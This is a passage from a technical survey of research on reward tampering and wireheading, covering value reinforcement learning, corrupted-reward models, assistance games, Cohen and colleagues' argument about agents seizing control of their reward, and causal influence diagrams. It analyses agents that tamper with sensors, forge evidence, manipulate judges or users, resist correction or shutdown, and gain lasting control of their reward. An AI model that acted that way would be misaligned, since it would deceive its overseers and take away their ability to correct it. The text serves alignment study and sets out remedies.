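| Lose, sensor fixed at 0 | 0 | No | Undefined |
| Lose, sensor swaps 1 and −1 | 1 (probability 2/3) or −1 (1/3) | No | 1/3 |

The constrained agent can't lose while fixing its sensor at 1, so it compares 0 for staying neutral with −1/3 for losing without tampering with the sensor, and stays neutral. The example has no winning position, so it shows that the agent avoids a loss but not that it would try to win.

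The last two rows contradict Everitt and Hutter's claim that fixing the sensor at 0 and swapping 1 with −1 are both consistency-preserving, whichever position the agent chooses. The claim is correct for the neutral position, where the judge awards 0 and both settings leave it at 0. In the losing position, neither setting meets the paper's definition. With the sensor fixed at 0, the agent is certain to observe 0, but neither candidate assigns 0 to a loss, so $B(0\mid s)=1$ and $C(0\mid s)=0$. With the swap, $B(1\mid s)=2/3$ and $C(1\mid s)=1/3$. The swap would meet the definition only if the two candidates were equally likely.

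They explain that these delusions preserve the relative likelihood of evidence for $u_1$ and $u_2$, but the swap reverses it. The expected weight of $u_2$ after a swapped loss is 2/3, up from 1/3. If the test permitted the swap, the agent would value a swapped loss at 1/3 and prefer it to staying neutral. The paper instead values it at −1/3, by applying the theorem to an action the theorem doesn't cover.

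The theorem still holds, since it concerns only actions that meet the definition. The conclusion about the chess agent also holds, because the agent has fewer permitted ways to lose than the paper lists and still prefers the neutral position.

### Recovering the utility beliefs

Designers have to find a prior $C(u)$ that agrees with $B$ wherever the sensor works. Everitt and Hutter suggest starting with $B$, which a reinforcement learner with a model of its environment already has, and calculating $C$ from it. They need a few states in which the sensor is certain to work, perhaps from a supervised run or a simulation. Each such state gives one equation for every possible reward $r_i$:

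$$B(r_i\mid s)=\sum_j C(u_j)\,C(r_i\mid s,u_j).$$

The agent supplies the left side, and every factor $C(r_i\mid s,u_j)$ is 0 or 1. Only the weights $C(u_j)$ are unknown. Let the vector $\mathbf b$ contain the known probabilities, $\mathbf c$ the unknown weights and the matrix $\mathbf M$ the zeros and ones. The equations are then $\mathbf b=\mathbf M\mathbf c$, and the least-squares solution is

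$$\mathbf c=(\mathbf M^{T}\mathbf M)^{-1}\mathbf M^{T}\mathbf b.$$

In the chess example, one loss with a working sensor is enough to determine the weights. The agent predicts a reward of −1 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3, and each reward fits only one candidate, so these probabilities are the two weights. In the neutral position both candidates predict 0, so the equations give only the fact that the weights add up to 1. Designers therefore need states on which the candidates disagree. They need at least as many states as the number of candidates divided by the number of rewards, and often more.

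Everitt and Hutter tested the method on a toy model with 20 states, which combine five inner states with four sensor settings. One setting leaves the reward unchanged, one reverses its sign, one always returns −3 and one always returns 3. Rewards are whole numbers from −3 to 3. The ten candidate utility functions are different combinations of a constant, a straight line and a sine wave, and simpler ones have more prior weight. Each agent chooses which state to enter.

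The reward maximiser always chose a state where the sensor returned 3. The constrained agent first used two well-chosen states with working sensors to recover $C$ from $B$ to high precision. It then chose from the actions that passed the test. Under most parameter settings, only states with working sensors passed. Reversing the sign usually failed because the prior was asymmetric, which is also why the swap fails in the chess example.

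The experiment confirms the calculation but is weak evidence that the method would work with beliefs learned from experience. Everitt and Hutter constructed $B$ from a prior over the same ten utility functions and an exact description of each sensor setting, which guaranteed that a matching $C$ existed. A learned $B$ might not match any prior over the candidates, and they leave open how good an approximation would have to be.

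An agent with an exact description of the sensor would also not need the test. It could use the description to predict the inner reward $\check r$ and maximise that directly. Everitt and Hutter think such an agent would probably solve wireheading, but fear that the description would be too hard to write for most real settings.

### Unlikely and accidental delusions

The test applies to every state an action might lead to, however improbable. A chess move with a one-in-a-million risk of causing a power surge that leaves the sensor stuck at 1 would fail it. If an agent assigned some probability to such accidents whatever it did, it would have no permitted actions. Everitt and Hutter exclude this case by assumption.

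They ask whether the condition could hold on average over states instead. For a single decision, the equality between $V$ and expected reward shows that it could, as long as some candidate fits every possible reading. If $B$ and $C$ give each reward the same overall probability after an action, the expected reward equals the expected utility under $C(u)$, as in the theorem. But the averaged condition would permit false high readings in one state if false low readings in another cancelled them out. It would also still exclude the chess move, since even a tiny risk of a surge normally prevents an exact match.

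Designers could make the test usable by allowing a small mismatch, though this would leave the agent a small incentive to seek false readings. If rewards range from −1 to 1 and an action has a 1% chance of leading to a deluded state, the false readings can add at most $0.01\times2=0.02$ to the action's value.

Even a strict test doesn't guarantee that the agent's sensor will keep working. In the neutral chess position, fixing the sensor at 0 passes the test and has the same value as leaving it alone, so the agent is indifferent between them. Everitt and Hutter assume that the sensor stays intact unless the agent deliberately interferes with it. They also use this assumption to justify updating on the observed reward. Bayes' rule requires the inner reward, but the observed reward equals it if the agent has no motive to tamper and so leaves its sensor alone.

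This is plausible when interfering takes effort that the agent could spend on its task. Everitt and Hutter add that altering a signal can never make it more informative, and they expect the agent to prefer accurate information about utility. Their formula doesn't support this expectation for a single decision, because the agent has no later choice that the information could improve. Only a version with many steps could produce the preference, and they left that for future work.

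### Manipulated judges and other kinds of evidence

The model assumes that the judge always awards the true utility of the state. A drugged or threatened judge would not, but designers could treat the judge's altered behaviour as part of the delusion function. If the agent foresees that a drugged judge will award 1 for a loss, then $B(1\mid s)$ is close to 1 while $C(1\mid s)$ is still 1/3, so drugging the judge fails the test. The test doesn't depend on how the agent makes the reward predictable.

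For the same reason, it can reject honest behaviour. Suppose the agent knows from the tournament rules that the judge will award −1 for a loss, but $C$ still gives $u_2$ a weight of 1/3. An honest loss is then rejected because $B(-1\mid s)=1$ but $C(-1\mid s)=2/3$. The consistency assumption excludes this case, so both $B$ and $C$ must include whatever the agent knows about the judge's awards.

An agent can also learn a utility function from evidence other than reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, it infers what people want from what they do. In one version of apprenticeship learning, it asks a person what to do next. Everitt and Hutter fit both into their framework by letting $r$ stand for the person's action or recommendation, and $C(r\mid s,u)$ for the probability of that response from someone with utility function $u$. Both kinds of agent can gain by falsifying the response to favour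 a utility function that is easier to satisfy.

Everitt and Hutter expect their constraint to carry over to these agents. For a single decision, the proof of the theorem applies unchanged, because it uses Bayes' rule and doesn't depend on $r$ being a reward. The consistency assumption becomes harder to satisfy, however, because designers would need an accurate model of how people with different values behave, including the mistakes they make.

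### Extending the test to many steps

In their 2018 report, Everitt and Hutter extend the test to agents that make many decisions. (The 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues on reward tampering supersedes this report.) The agent now has a separate reward predictor, which learns the reward function from data that people supply. The predictor's beliefs $\hat\xi$ may be cruder than the agent's own beliefs $\xi$. For example, the predictor might treat all data as reliable. The agent judges a plan by the rewards that the predictor would give after learning from future data, so the agent can gain by corrupting that data.

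In one example, the predictor is a table of histories and the rewards people have reported for them, and it returns the latest entry for a given history. Suppose the true reward is always below 1/2 and the discount factor is 0.9. An honest plan is then worth at most $0.5/(1-0.9)=5$, while a plan that writes a reward of 1 into the table for whatever has just happened is worth $1/(1-0.9)=10$.

To prevent this, Everitt and Hutter propose a test they call corruption detection. At step $t$, a policy $\pi$ passes if, for every candidate reward function $R$,

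$$\hat\xi(R\mid h_{<t})=\mathbb E^{\pi}_{\xi}\big[\hat\xi(R\mid h_{1:k})\,\big|\,h_{<t}\big],$$

where the histories include the data and $k$ is a later step. The left side is the predictor's current belief in $R$, and the right side is what the agent expects that belief to be if it follows $\pi$. A plan to flood a Bayesian predictor with data in favour of a function that always gives the maximum reward would fail. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) gives a related definition, in which a learning process is unriggable if the expected final belief is the same for every policy.

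The proof in the 2018 report uses a stricter condition than this test. For each possible sequence of future actions and observations, the predictor's later belief, averaged only over the data, must equal its current belief. As in the 2016 proof, the current beliefs then replace the later ones in the value.

The stricter condition excludes plans that use what the predictor learns. The drone in the earlier example doesn't know whether a customer is at home or at work. If it checks and then delivers to the right place, the predictor's belief in "work" will be 0 or 1, with an average of 0.5, so the plan passes the weaker test. But the drone delivers to the office only when it has learned that the customer is there, so the expected belief given that delivery is 1, and the plan fails the stricter condition.

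The looser test lets the drone learn, but it also permits the robot that rewires people at random, as long as each answer is equally likely. The proof therefore doesn't show that the proposed test removes the incentive to manipulate.

Everitt and Hutter also worry that no policy may pass the test. Suppose the agent already knows that the customer is at work, but the predictor still assigns each place a probability of 0.5. Any plan that lets the predictor receive undistorted data will raise its probability for "work" to 1, so the plan fails the test. They suggest comparing the predictor's expected belief under a plan with its expected belief under some default policy. If the default is to let the data through, plans that do the same will pass and plans to block the data will fail. The designers then have to choose a default that doesn't manipulate anyone.

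### A single Bayesian reasoner

An agent that uses one set of beliefs for both jobs needs no test. The 2018 report calls this an integrated Bayesian agent. It has beliefs about the true reward function $R$, which its actions cannot affect, and takes the predicted rewards from those same beliefs. Its value for a policy is

$$\sum_R \xi(R)\;\mathbb E^{\pi}_{\xi}\Big[\sum_{k} R(h_{1:k})\,\Big|\,R\Big],$$

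leaving out the discount factor. The policy can change what happens if $R$ is correct, but not the probability $\xi(R)$ that it is. This is the assumption that Dewey's footnote lacked.

The drone still has a reason to check where the customer is before delivering. It would gain nothing by falsifying the address, because that would not move the customer. The main drawback is practical, since full Bayesian reasoning often requires too much computation and engineers prefer to build systems from separate components.

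The theorems about both designs concern only what Everitt and Hutter call a direct incentive, in which the agent prefers a plan because of how the plan affects the predictor's data. To isolate this effect, they compare policies that produce the same actions and observations but different data. They admit this setup is somewhat contrived, because an agent with better data would normally act differently.

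An agent can also corrupt its data without intending to. In another example from the report, an action has the side effect of recording that repeating it earns a reward of 1. Because the agent judges its options by the predictor's current table, it may repeat the action forever after taking it once. People could enter low rewards for the action in advance, which might stop the agent from trying it, but a more destructive action could overwrite those entries.

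## 2016–2022: whether corruptible evidence can settle the goal

Value reinforcement learning removes an agent's motive to falsify its evidence, but the agent can still learn the wrong goal if the evidence is misleading for some other reason. Between 2016 and 2022, researchers studied what an agent can learn about its goal when some of its evidence may be wrong, and whether it can ever rule out that the evidence itself is the goal.

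### A goal that only the person knows

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the reward signal with a game between a person and a robot. Researchers also call this an assistance game. Both players receive the same payoff,

$$R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta),$$

where $s$ is the state of the world, $a^H$ and $a^R$ are the actions of the person and the robot, and $\theta$ describes what the person wants. The person knows $\theta$ from the start and the robot doesn't. At each step both see the state and each other's actions, but the robot never sees the payoff, so it has to infer $\theta$ from what the person does.

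In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a robot that watches someone on a typical morning might infer that the person wants coffee, adopt that goal as its own, and try to get coffee for itself. In an assistance game, the robot's objective is always the person's payoff, so it learns to bring them coffee.

In an example from the paper, a person and a robot make office supplies. The person values each paperclip at $\theta$ and each staple at $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ lies between 0 and 1. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. The robot initially considers every value of $\theta$ equally likely. Without a demonstration, its best choice is 50 of each, which is worth 50 to the person. If the person makes two paperclips, and the robot assumes that people make what they value most, it concludes that $\theta$ is above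 0.5, with an average of 0.75. It then makes 90 paperclips, for an expected value of 67.5.

A person with $\theta=0.52$ should make one of each instead. Their own two items are then worth 1 instead of 1.04, but the robot responds by making 50 of each, worth 50, instead of 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that doing a task efficiently is generally not the best way to teach it, so designers should expect people to act inefficiently on purpose.

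### What the robot gains by manipulating the person

As with the integrated Bayesian agent, the robot's policy can't change the probability that a particular $\theta$ is correct. If the robot threatens the person into making paperclips and understands the threat's effect, it will learn nothing from the demonstration. It would then make 50 of each and expect a value of 50, compared with 67.5 after an honest demonstration.

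This protection depends on the robot's model of the person. To update its beliefs, the robot needs to know how likely a person with each possible $\theta$ is to act in a given way, including when frightened, drugged or mistaken. If the model is wrong, the robot can misjudge what the person wants even when nobody has tampered with anything and it has no motive to. For example, suppose a person with $\theta=0.2$ makes two paperclips out of habit. If the robot takes this as a preference, it will make 90 paperclips worth 18, when 90 staples would have been worth 72.

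A wrong model can also restore the motive to manipulate evidence if engineers use a separate component to interpret the person's actions, like the reward predictor in Everitt and Hutter's 2018 report. If that component treats every paperclip the person makes as a free choice, a robot that knows threats produce paperclips can use threats to control its own evidence.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that $\theta$ never changes and that the robot sees the person's actions directly. Their game therefore also can't represent tampering in which the robot changes what the person wants or puts a picture in front of its camera.

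### A model of corrupted reward

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent in an assistance game that misreads one of its supervisor's actions as a wish to stay in a particular state, and so greatly overvalues that state. The paper treats this as the same problem as a house robot that gets maximum reward by standing in the shower, where water short-circuits its reward sensor. In both cases the observed reward is systematically wrong. Random noise would average out over many readings, but the robot's sensor reads 1 every time it is in the shower.

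Their model adds one element to a standard reinforcement-learning environment. Each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1, and a corruption function $C_s$ turns it into the observed reward

$$\hat R(s)=C_s(\dot R(s)).$$

The corruption function $C$ resembles the delusion function in value reinforcement learning, but it also covers corruption the agent didn't cause, such as a software bug or a badly chosen score. The agent doesn't know $C$ or the true reward function $\dot R$. Everitt and colleagues measure its performance by regret, the true reward it loses compared with an agent that knew the environment from the start.

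If every reward function and every corruption function is possible, no policy can have a worst-case regret less than half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image in which

$$\dot R^-(s)=1-\dot R(s),\qquad C^-_s(x)=C_s(1-x).$$

Good and bad states swap, but the observed rewards are the same because $C^-_s(\dot R^-(s))=C_s(\dot R(s))$. The agent therefore acts identically in both environments. Over $t$ steps, its true rewards in the two environments add up to $t$, so a higher total in one means an equally lower total in the other.

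Suppose the house robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. It should stay in the shower if these readings are correct, but in the kitchen if they are reversed. The robot can guarantee an average reward of 0.5 by dividing its time equally between the two rooms. Any other plan averages less than that in one of the two cases.

The theorem allows observed rewards that have no connection with true rewards, and Everitt and colleagues say that it isn't surprising. Their next result is more troubling for value learners. They assume that only a few states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that good states are common. They then consider a reward maximiser and a Bayesian agent that maximises expected true reward, using observed reward only as evidence. Let $n$ be the number of states that might be corrupt. If two or more of them can be corrupt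 at once, there are environments in which both agents lose

$$1-\frac1n$$

of true reward per step in the long run. With ten such states, the loss is 0.9.

The construction relies on the Bayesian agent settling, after it explores, on whichever state looks best given its prior and the observed rewards. In the unlucky environment, that state has the lowest true reward, 0.1, while the state with the lowest observed reward has a true reward of 1. The agent would see exactly the same rewards in an environment where its choice was right, so more visits don't reveal the mistake.

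This result is a worst case within an environment class built for the proof. A Bayesian agent with a good prior could still do well on average. But the agent can do as badly as the reward maximiser even though its objective places no value on false rewards, so it needs better evidence as well as the right objective.

Everitt and colleagues also suggest reducing the damage by choosing at random among states with high observed reward. If 100 states look good and at most two are corrupt, a random choice has at most a 2% chance of picking a corrupt one. An agent that instead seeks the highest observed reward may head directly for a corrupt state. Random choice works only when good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones, and the agent still doesn't learn which states are corrupt.

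### Reports made from other states

In standard reinforcement learning, the agent learns a state's reward only by visiting that state. If the reward it observes in the shower is falsely high, observations from other states can't correct it. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, in which an agent in state $s$ may receive a report $\hat R_s(s')$ about a different state $s'$. Stories can provide such reports, since they describe events happening elsewhere. A person can also evaluate a situation the agent is not in. In an assistance game, the person's choice shows which of the reachable states they prefer.

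Suppose the house robot can visit a kitchen, a hall and a shower. It knows that at most one room corrupts the reports it receives there, but not which one. The true reward is 1 in the kitchen and 0 in the other two rooms, and the shower is the room that corrupts reports.

| Where the robot is | Report about the kitchen | Report about the hall | Report about the shower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
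| Hall | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shower | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Majority | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the robot could learn each room's reward only from that room, it would see 1 in the kitchen, 0 in the hall and 1 in the shower. These readings could all be correct, or any one of them could be false, so the robot couldn't tell whether the kitchen or the shower was the corrupt room. With decoupled feedback, it has three reports about each room and at most one of them is wrong, so the majority is always right.

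More generally, if at most $q$ states are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's true reward when it receives reports about it from more than $2q$ states. Here $q=1$, so three reports are always enough. Two are enough if they match, since they can't both be wrong, but not if they conflict. A single report is enough if it comes from a state that designers have made safe, such as the laboratory where they built the robot. If every state meets one of these conditions, the Bayesian agent's average regret falls to zero in the long run.

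Learning may take a long time. The proof bounds the expected number of steps by

$$4D\,|\mathcal A|^{2D}\,|\mathcal S|^3,$$

where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions, $|\mathcal S|$ the number of states and $D$ the number of steps needed to travel between the two states that are furthest apart. For the three rooms, with one action leading straight to each, this is 972 steps. With four actions and $D=10$, the middle factor alone is about a trillion. The proof uses an agent that explores by wandering at random, so an agent that planned its route should be much faster.

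The more serious limitation is the assumption that corruption depends on where the agent is, not on which state the report describes. This is reasonable for a sensor that fails in the shower, but not for a supervisor who is wrong about the shower wherever the robot is, because all three reports would then contain the same error and the majority would confirm it. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that irrational behaviour and biased evaluations probably need different assumptions.

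An agent that alters its own receiver is another difficult case, because it carries the damage from room to room. The formal model treats "kitchen with an altered receiver" as a different state from "kitchen", so there may be as many corrupt states as uncorrupted ones. The agent can rely on the vote only if it collects enough uncorrupted reports and gives the altered receiver no more votes than the limit $q$. Later researchers tested decoupled feedback on trained agents.

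### When the signal could be the goal

The corrupted-reward model assumes that the true goal is something other than the observed reward. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an agent learning its goal from evidence can't assume this. When people send a large reward because they are satisfied with something in the world, the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied them, and no observation can refute that conclusion.

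Their thought experiment involves a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 showing how good the world is. A camera reads the number and a computer passes it to the agent as its reward. Even with this perfect measure, the agent can explain its past rewards in more than one way. According to the box model, its reward equals the number on the box. According to the camera model, it equals the number the camera sees. The two numbers have always been the same, so each model fits the data equally well. By Bayes' rule,

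$$\frac{P(\text{camera model}\mid h)}{P(\text{box model}\mid h)}=\frac{P(\text{camera model})}{P(\text{box model})}$$

for every history $h$ in which the numbers agree. More training of the same kind never changes this ratio.

The agent can test which model is right by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it between the box and the camera. Its reward will match the number on the paper, which rules out the box model. The agent then has a reason to control what the camera sees for as long as possible.

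Cohen set out the assumptions behind this conclusion in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would. Cohen imagines an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games 50 times each. To do well, it has to work out early in each game what earns reward.
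2. The agent plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. The agent doesn't start out thinking that the box model is far more plausible than the camera model.
4. The agent can test the models cheaply.
5. The agent is able to gain lasting control over its reward.

In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter concluded that humanity probably could not survive the deployment of a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner. That conclusion depends heavily on the last assumption. The first four assumptions support only the claim that the agent will test the models and come to favour the camera model. To threaten everyone, the agent must also be able to overcome people who try to stop it, and gain enough from permanent control to make the attempt worthwhile.

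Cohen's interviewers suggested that the agent could take easier routes, such as sealing itself in a room with its paper or overwriting its own memory. He replied that people would soon shut down an agent that did only this, and that a comet might still hit the room. An agent that maximises expected reward would use more resources even to reduce its chance of losing control from one in a million to one in ten million, provided that it cares about the distant future and its objective doesn't penalise using those resources.

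### How low the prior has to be

In 2016 Everitt and Hutter noticed the same problem in value reinforcement learning. A candidate utility function that equals the observed reward is always consistent with the rewards the agent has seen, even if the agent has interfered with its sensor. They said such functions might have too little prior weight to ever give the agent enough reason to wirehead.

This is a good reply for a single decision. If rewards range from −1 to 1 and the function that values the signal has a weight of 0.001, it can add at most 0.002 to the value of a false reading. But its weight grows as evidence eliminates other candidates, because evidence never eliminates this one. Suppose the correct function has a prior weight of 0.01 and evidence eventually rules out every candidate except these two. The function that values the signal then has a weight of $0.001/0.011$, or about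 9%. Its prior therefore has to be low compared with the correct function's prior, which may itself be very low if designers start with a large class of candidates.

A long future also makes a small probability more important. Suppose an agent gives the camera model a probability $p$, has $N$ steps left and expects an average reward of $\bar r$ by doing its task. If the camera model is right, it can get 1 at every step. Ignoring the cost of taking control, a test that sacrifices $c$ units of reward is worthwhile when

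$$pN(1-\bar r)>c.$$

With $p=0.001$, $N=1{,}000{,}000$ and $\bar r=0.8$, the agent would give up as much as 200 units of reward to run a test, which is what it earns in 250 ordinary steps. In the interview, Cohen describes the opposite case, where an agent shouldn't bother with a test because it considers one hypothesis a billion times more likely than the other and cares only about its next five rewards. Everitt and Hutter's reply can therefore work, but how low the prior must be depends on the agent's horizon and on how much reward it must give up to run a test.

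### The same ambiguity in assistance games

Cohen and colleagues state their result for an idealised agent whose observations inform it about its goal, so the argument isn't limited to numerical rewards. They also have concerns about inverse reinforcement learning, one of the proposed remedies. In an assistance game, the robot learns about its goal from a person's actions instead of a reward. Every accurate recording of those actions fits both the hypothesis that the robot's goal is the $\theta$ that led the person to act and the hypothesis that its goal is whatever preference the recording indicates.

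The office-supplies example shows what this could do to a robot's choices. Suppose the robot can forge a recording that indicates $\theta=1$, but would then miss the real demonstration. If the recording defines the goal, forging it lets the robot make 90 paperclips worth 90, compared with 67.5 after an honest demonstration. If the person's actual preference defines the goal, the forgery contains no information, and 90 paperclips are worth only 45 on average. The robot prefers to forge the recording and make paperclips when the probability $p$ that the recording defines the goal satisfies

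$$90p+45(1-p)>67.5,$$

which means that $p$ must be above 0.5. The robot receives no reward in this game, so unlike the agent with the camera it can't check which hypothesis is right by trying the forgery. It has to rely on its prior. This makes the low-prior reply stronger here than for an agent that can run a cheap test, although a larger gain from forgery would lower the threshold.

In the formal game, $p$ is zero because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that $\theta$ belongs to the person and that the robot sees the person's actions directly. To make these assumptions true of a physical robot, designers would have to solve the problem Hibbard's agent had in finding John Smith, and rule out every hypothesis that equates the recording with the person.

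### Objections to the argument

The third assumption is the easiest to deny, because it doesn't hold for every agent. Cohen told Hear This Idea that it probably fails for a program that only plays chess. The model "I get reward when I win" is much simpler than one that includes the Earth, a computer simulating the game and some way to interfere with it. Unlike this program, the chess agent in the earlier examples already understands its own sensor. An agent that does useful work among computers and cameras would also need to understand them, so the camera model would add little complexity.

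One of the interviewers proposed making the camera model less plausible by covering the camera during training and telling the agent that these rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the agent would also receive this message through some physical signal, such as a button. It could then adopt a slightly more complicated model, in which its reward is what the camera sees when nobody presses the button. He thought repeating such corrections might eventually make the camera model too complicated to consider, and said he would like people to investigate this.

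Decoupled feedback allows a similar reply. A robot in the kitchen could receive a report that covering the camera is worth 0, which would contradict the simple camera model even if the robot had never covered the camera. But the robot could still believe that a state is worth whatever value it ends up with in the reports, which would give the robot a reason to change them. The majority vote works because Everitt and colleagues assume that the reports describe a true reward that exists independently of the reports.

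Other remedies make the second assumption false. Cohen has designed an agent that violates it, and he considers the assumption likely to hold only if nobody makes a special effort to avoid it. An agent that cares about only the next few rewards has little reason to run a test whose benefits come later, and a sufficiently risk-averse agent might avoid the test because it could go badly. An imitator copies what a person would do, so it would test the camera only if it expected the person to. These designs avoid the argument by giving up some of the long-term planning that makes a reinforcement learner useful.

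Critics have also objected to the step from the first assumption to the agent's motive. They can accept that the agent forms good hypotheses about reward while denying that it uses them to decide what to pursue. A monk may know that a drug would feel more rewarding than meditation and still refuse it, and an agent might likewise understand exactly where its reward comes from and want something else. A related objection is that the best video-game player wants to win the game, whereas a reward maximiser would abandon it for a false score.

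Cohen answers that the agent's deeper motives don't matter if it uses observed reward to refine its idea of success and then pursues success. That is correct for agents that behave this way, but the monk doesn't. Whether training produces agents like the monk is a separate, empirical dispute. Even an agent with no interest in reward may want to control the reward button, because people could use the button to train it to want something else.

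## 2019–2021: causal diagrams of the remaining tampering incentives

An agent has a reason to control its reward button only if doing so can affect what it is trying to maximise. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and colleagues, revised March 2021) uses causal diagrams to find such incentives in an ordinary reward maximiser and in several designs proposed to replace it.

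### Reading a causal influence diagram

A causal influence diagram has three kinds of node. A chance node represents something in the world, a decision node represents a choice by the agent, and a utility node represents a quantity the agent tries to maximise. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second, except that arrows into a decision node show what the agent knows when it chooses.

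*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) describes a program that recommends posts to a user and maximises clicks. In its causal diagram, the posts are the decision and the clicks are the utility. One arrow runs directly from posts to clicks, because people click on what interests them. Another runs from posts to the user's later opinions, and from there to clicks. The program may therefore gain by changing the user's opinions, for example if emotional users click more predictably.

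To define this incentive, let $D$ be the decision, $U$ the total utility and $X$ any other node. Suppose the agent acts optimally, but $X$ takes the value it would have had under some other decision $d$. Write the resulting utility as $U_{X_d}$. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d}\mid \mathrm{pa}^D]\neq\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U\mid \mathrm{pa}^D],$$

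where $\mathrm{pa}^D$ is what the agent knows when it decides. In other words, the agent's influence on $X$ makes a difference to its utility. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from $D$ through $X$ to a utility node. (Choosing a whole policy counts as one decision.)

The path has to start at the decision. The program would benefit if it could choose the opinions users already hold when they arrive, but it can't affect them. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) excludes such cases because an incentive to control something should help predict what the agent does.

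If there is no path through $X$, the agent has no incentive to control it, whatever the probabilities and utilities are. A path shows only that an incentive is possible. If emotional and calm users clicked equally predictably, the path through opinions would still exist, but the program might gain nothing by influencing them.

Some paths in a causal diagram reach the utility only through the agent's own later decisions. For example, cleaning its camera improves a chess agent's position only by letting it choose better moves afterwards. Everitt and colleagues don't count such a path as a reason to tamper, because the agent gains only by making its information more useful.

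Designers can remove an incentive by changing the objective. For example, the recommender could maximise the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. The user's later opinions would then have no arrow to the utility in the diagram. The model must not learn from clicks that earlier recommendations influenced, or its predictions would include the effect of manipulation. Everitt and colleagues suggest training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it on its own.

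### The diagram of an ordinary reward maximiser

Consider an agent whose first action, $A_1$, can affect three things. One is the state of the world, $S_2$. Another is the reward function, $\Theta^R_2$, which calculates the reward. The third is the observation function, $\Theta^O_2$, which determines what the camera shows in each state, including the effect of anything stuck to the lens. The observation and reward are then

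$$O_2=O(S_2;\Theta^O_2),\qquad R_2=R(O_2;\Theta^R_2).$$

The agent can increase its reward along three paths:

$$\begin{aligned}
&A_1\to S_2\to O_2\to R_2 &&\text{(doing the task)}\\
&A_1\to\Theta^R_2\to R_2 &&\text{(reward-function tampering)}\\
&A_1\to\Theta^O_2\to O_2\to R_2 &&\text{(input tampering)}
\end{aligned}$$

The two tampering paths have different middle nodes, so a design that removes one may leave the other.

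Everitt and colleagues illustrate reward-function tampering with a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. At each step, its reward is

$$R_t=\Theta^{\text{diamond}}_t\times(\text{diamonds in the goal area})+\Theta^{\text{rock}}_t\times(\text{rocks in the goal area}).$$

The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly gives 1 for a rock and −1 for a diamond. The agent corrects the mistake if it passes a tile that represents the user. It can also step on two other tiles, each of which switches one of the values between 1 and −1. The direct route to the objects passes the user's tile, but the agent can walk around that tile.

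The grid contains one diamond and two rocks. Suppose they all fit in the goal area. The table gives the reward per step once the agent has finished moving them.

| Plan | Observed reward | Value by the initial function | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the user and gather the rocks | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Pass the user and gather the diamond | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Avoid the user, switch the diamond value and gather everything | 3 | 1 | −1 |

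An ordinary reward maximiser chooses the last plan. If the objects ended up in the same places but the reward function were unchanged, the agent would receive 1 instead of 3. The definition of an instrumental control incentive measures this difference.

Whether this plan counts as tampering depends on how the designers interpret the grid. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary model of the environment doesn't distinguish the reward function from the rest of the state. They add that distinction, and the condition that the agent should neither walk around the user nor step on the value tiles. Another version of the grid borrows from the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, in which players push words around to change the rules, so the same move could be either tampering or skilful play.

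### Optimising the current reward function

One remedy is for the agent to judge its plans by the reward function in force when it chooses. At step $k$, an ordinary reward maximiser considers the sum on the left, while an agent that optimises its current reward function considers the sum on the right:

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m}R(S_t;\Theta^R_t)\qquad\text{becomes}\qquad\sum_{t=k+1}^{m}R(S_t;\Theta^R_k).$$

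This is current-utility evaluation applied to a reward function. Everitt and colleagues credit the idea to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed it in 2007 for programs that could rewrite all their own code. This evaluation removes the path $A_1\to\Theta^R_2\to R_2$. The current function, $\Theta^R_1$, still affects the agent's score, but it was in place before the agent acted.

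The agent needs to be able to apply its reward function to states it has only imagined. A model that predicts rewards from experience is not a safe substitute. If the agent accidentally steps on a value tile a few times, an accurate model will learn that this can increase the observed reward, and the agent may start doing it deliberately.

The reward function may also change between steps, so the agent may undo its earlier work. For example, it might push rocks into the goal area and then remove them to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues call this time-inconsistency (TI) and describe two ways for an agent to plan for it.

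A TI-considering agent predicts that a new reward function would change its later actions. This leaves the path

$$A_1\to\Theta^R_2\to A_2\to S_3\to R_3,$$

where the initial function still determines $R_3$. The agent can use this path to keep its later self working towards its present goal. In the table, it chooses the plan with the highest value by the initial function, so it avoids the user and gathers rocks. Dewey's observation-utility maximiser and the realistic agent in the theorems on self-modification both behave this way.

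The drawback is that, like those agents, it resists correction. Everitt and colleagues imagine an expert and a fool who chase the agent to give it feedback. At first it runs from both. Once one of them catches it and changes its reward function, it runs only from the other, even if that is the expert.

Like the ignorant agent in the earlier work on self-modification, a TI-ignoring agent does not account for how a new reward function would change its later actions. In the diagram of its planning, $\Theta^R_2$ has no arrow to $A_2$, so no path passes through the future reward function. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to a 2016 method by Laurent Orseau and Armstrong for making agents safe to interrupt.

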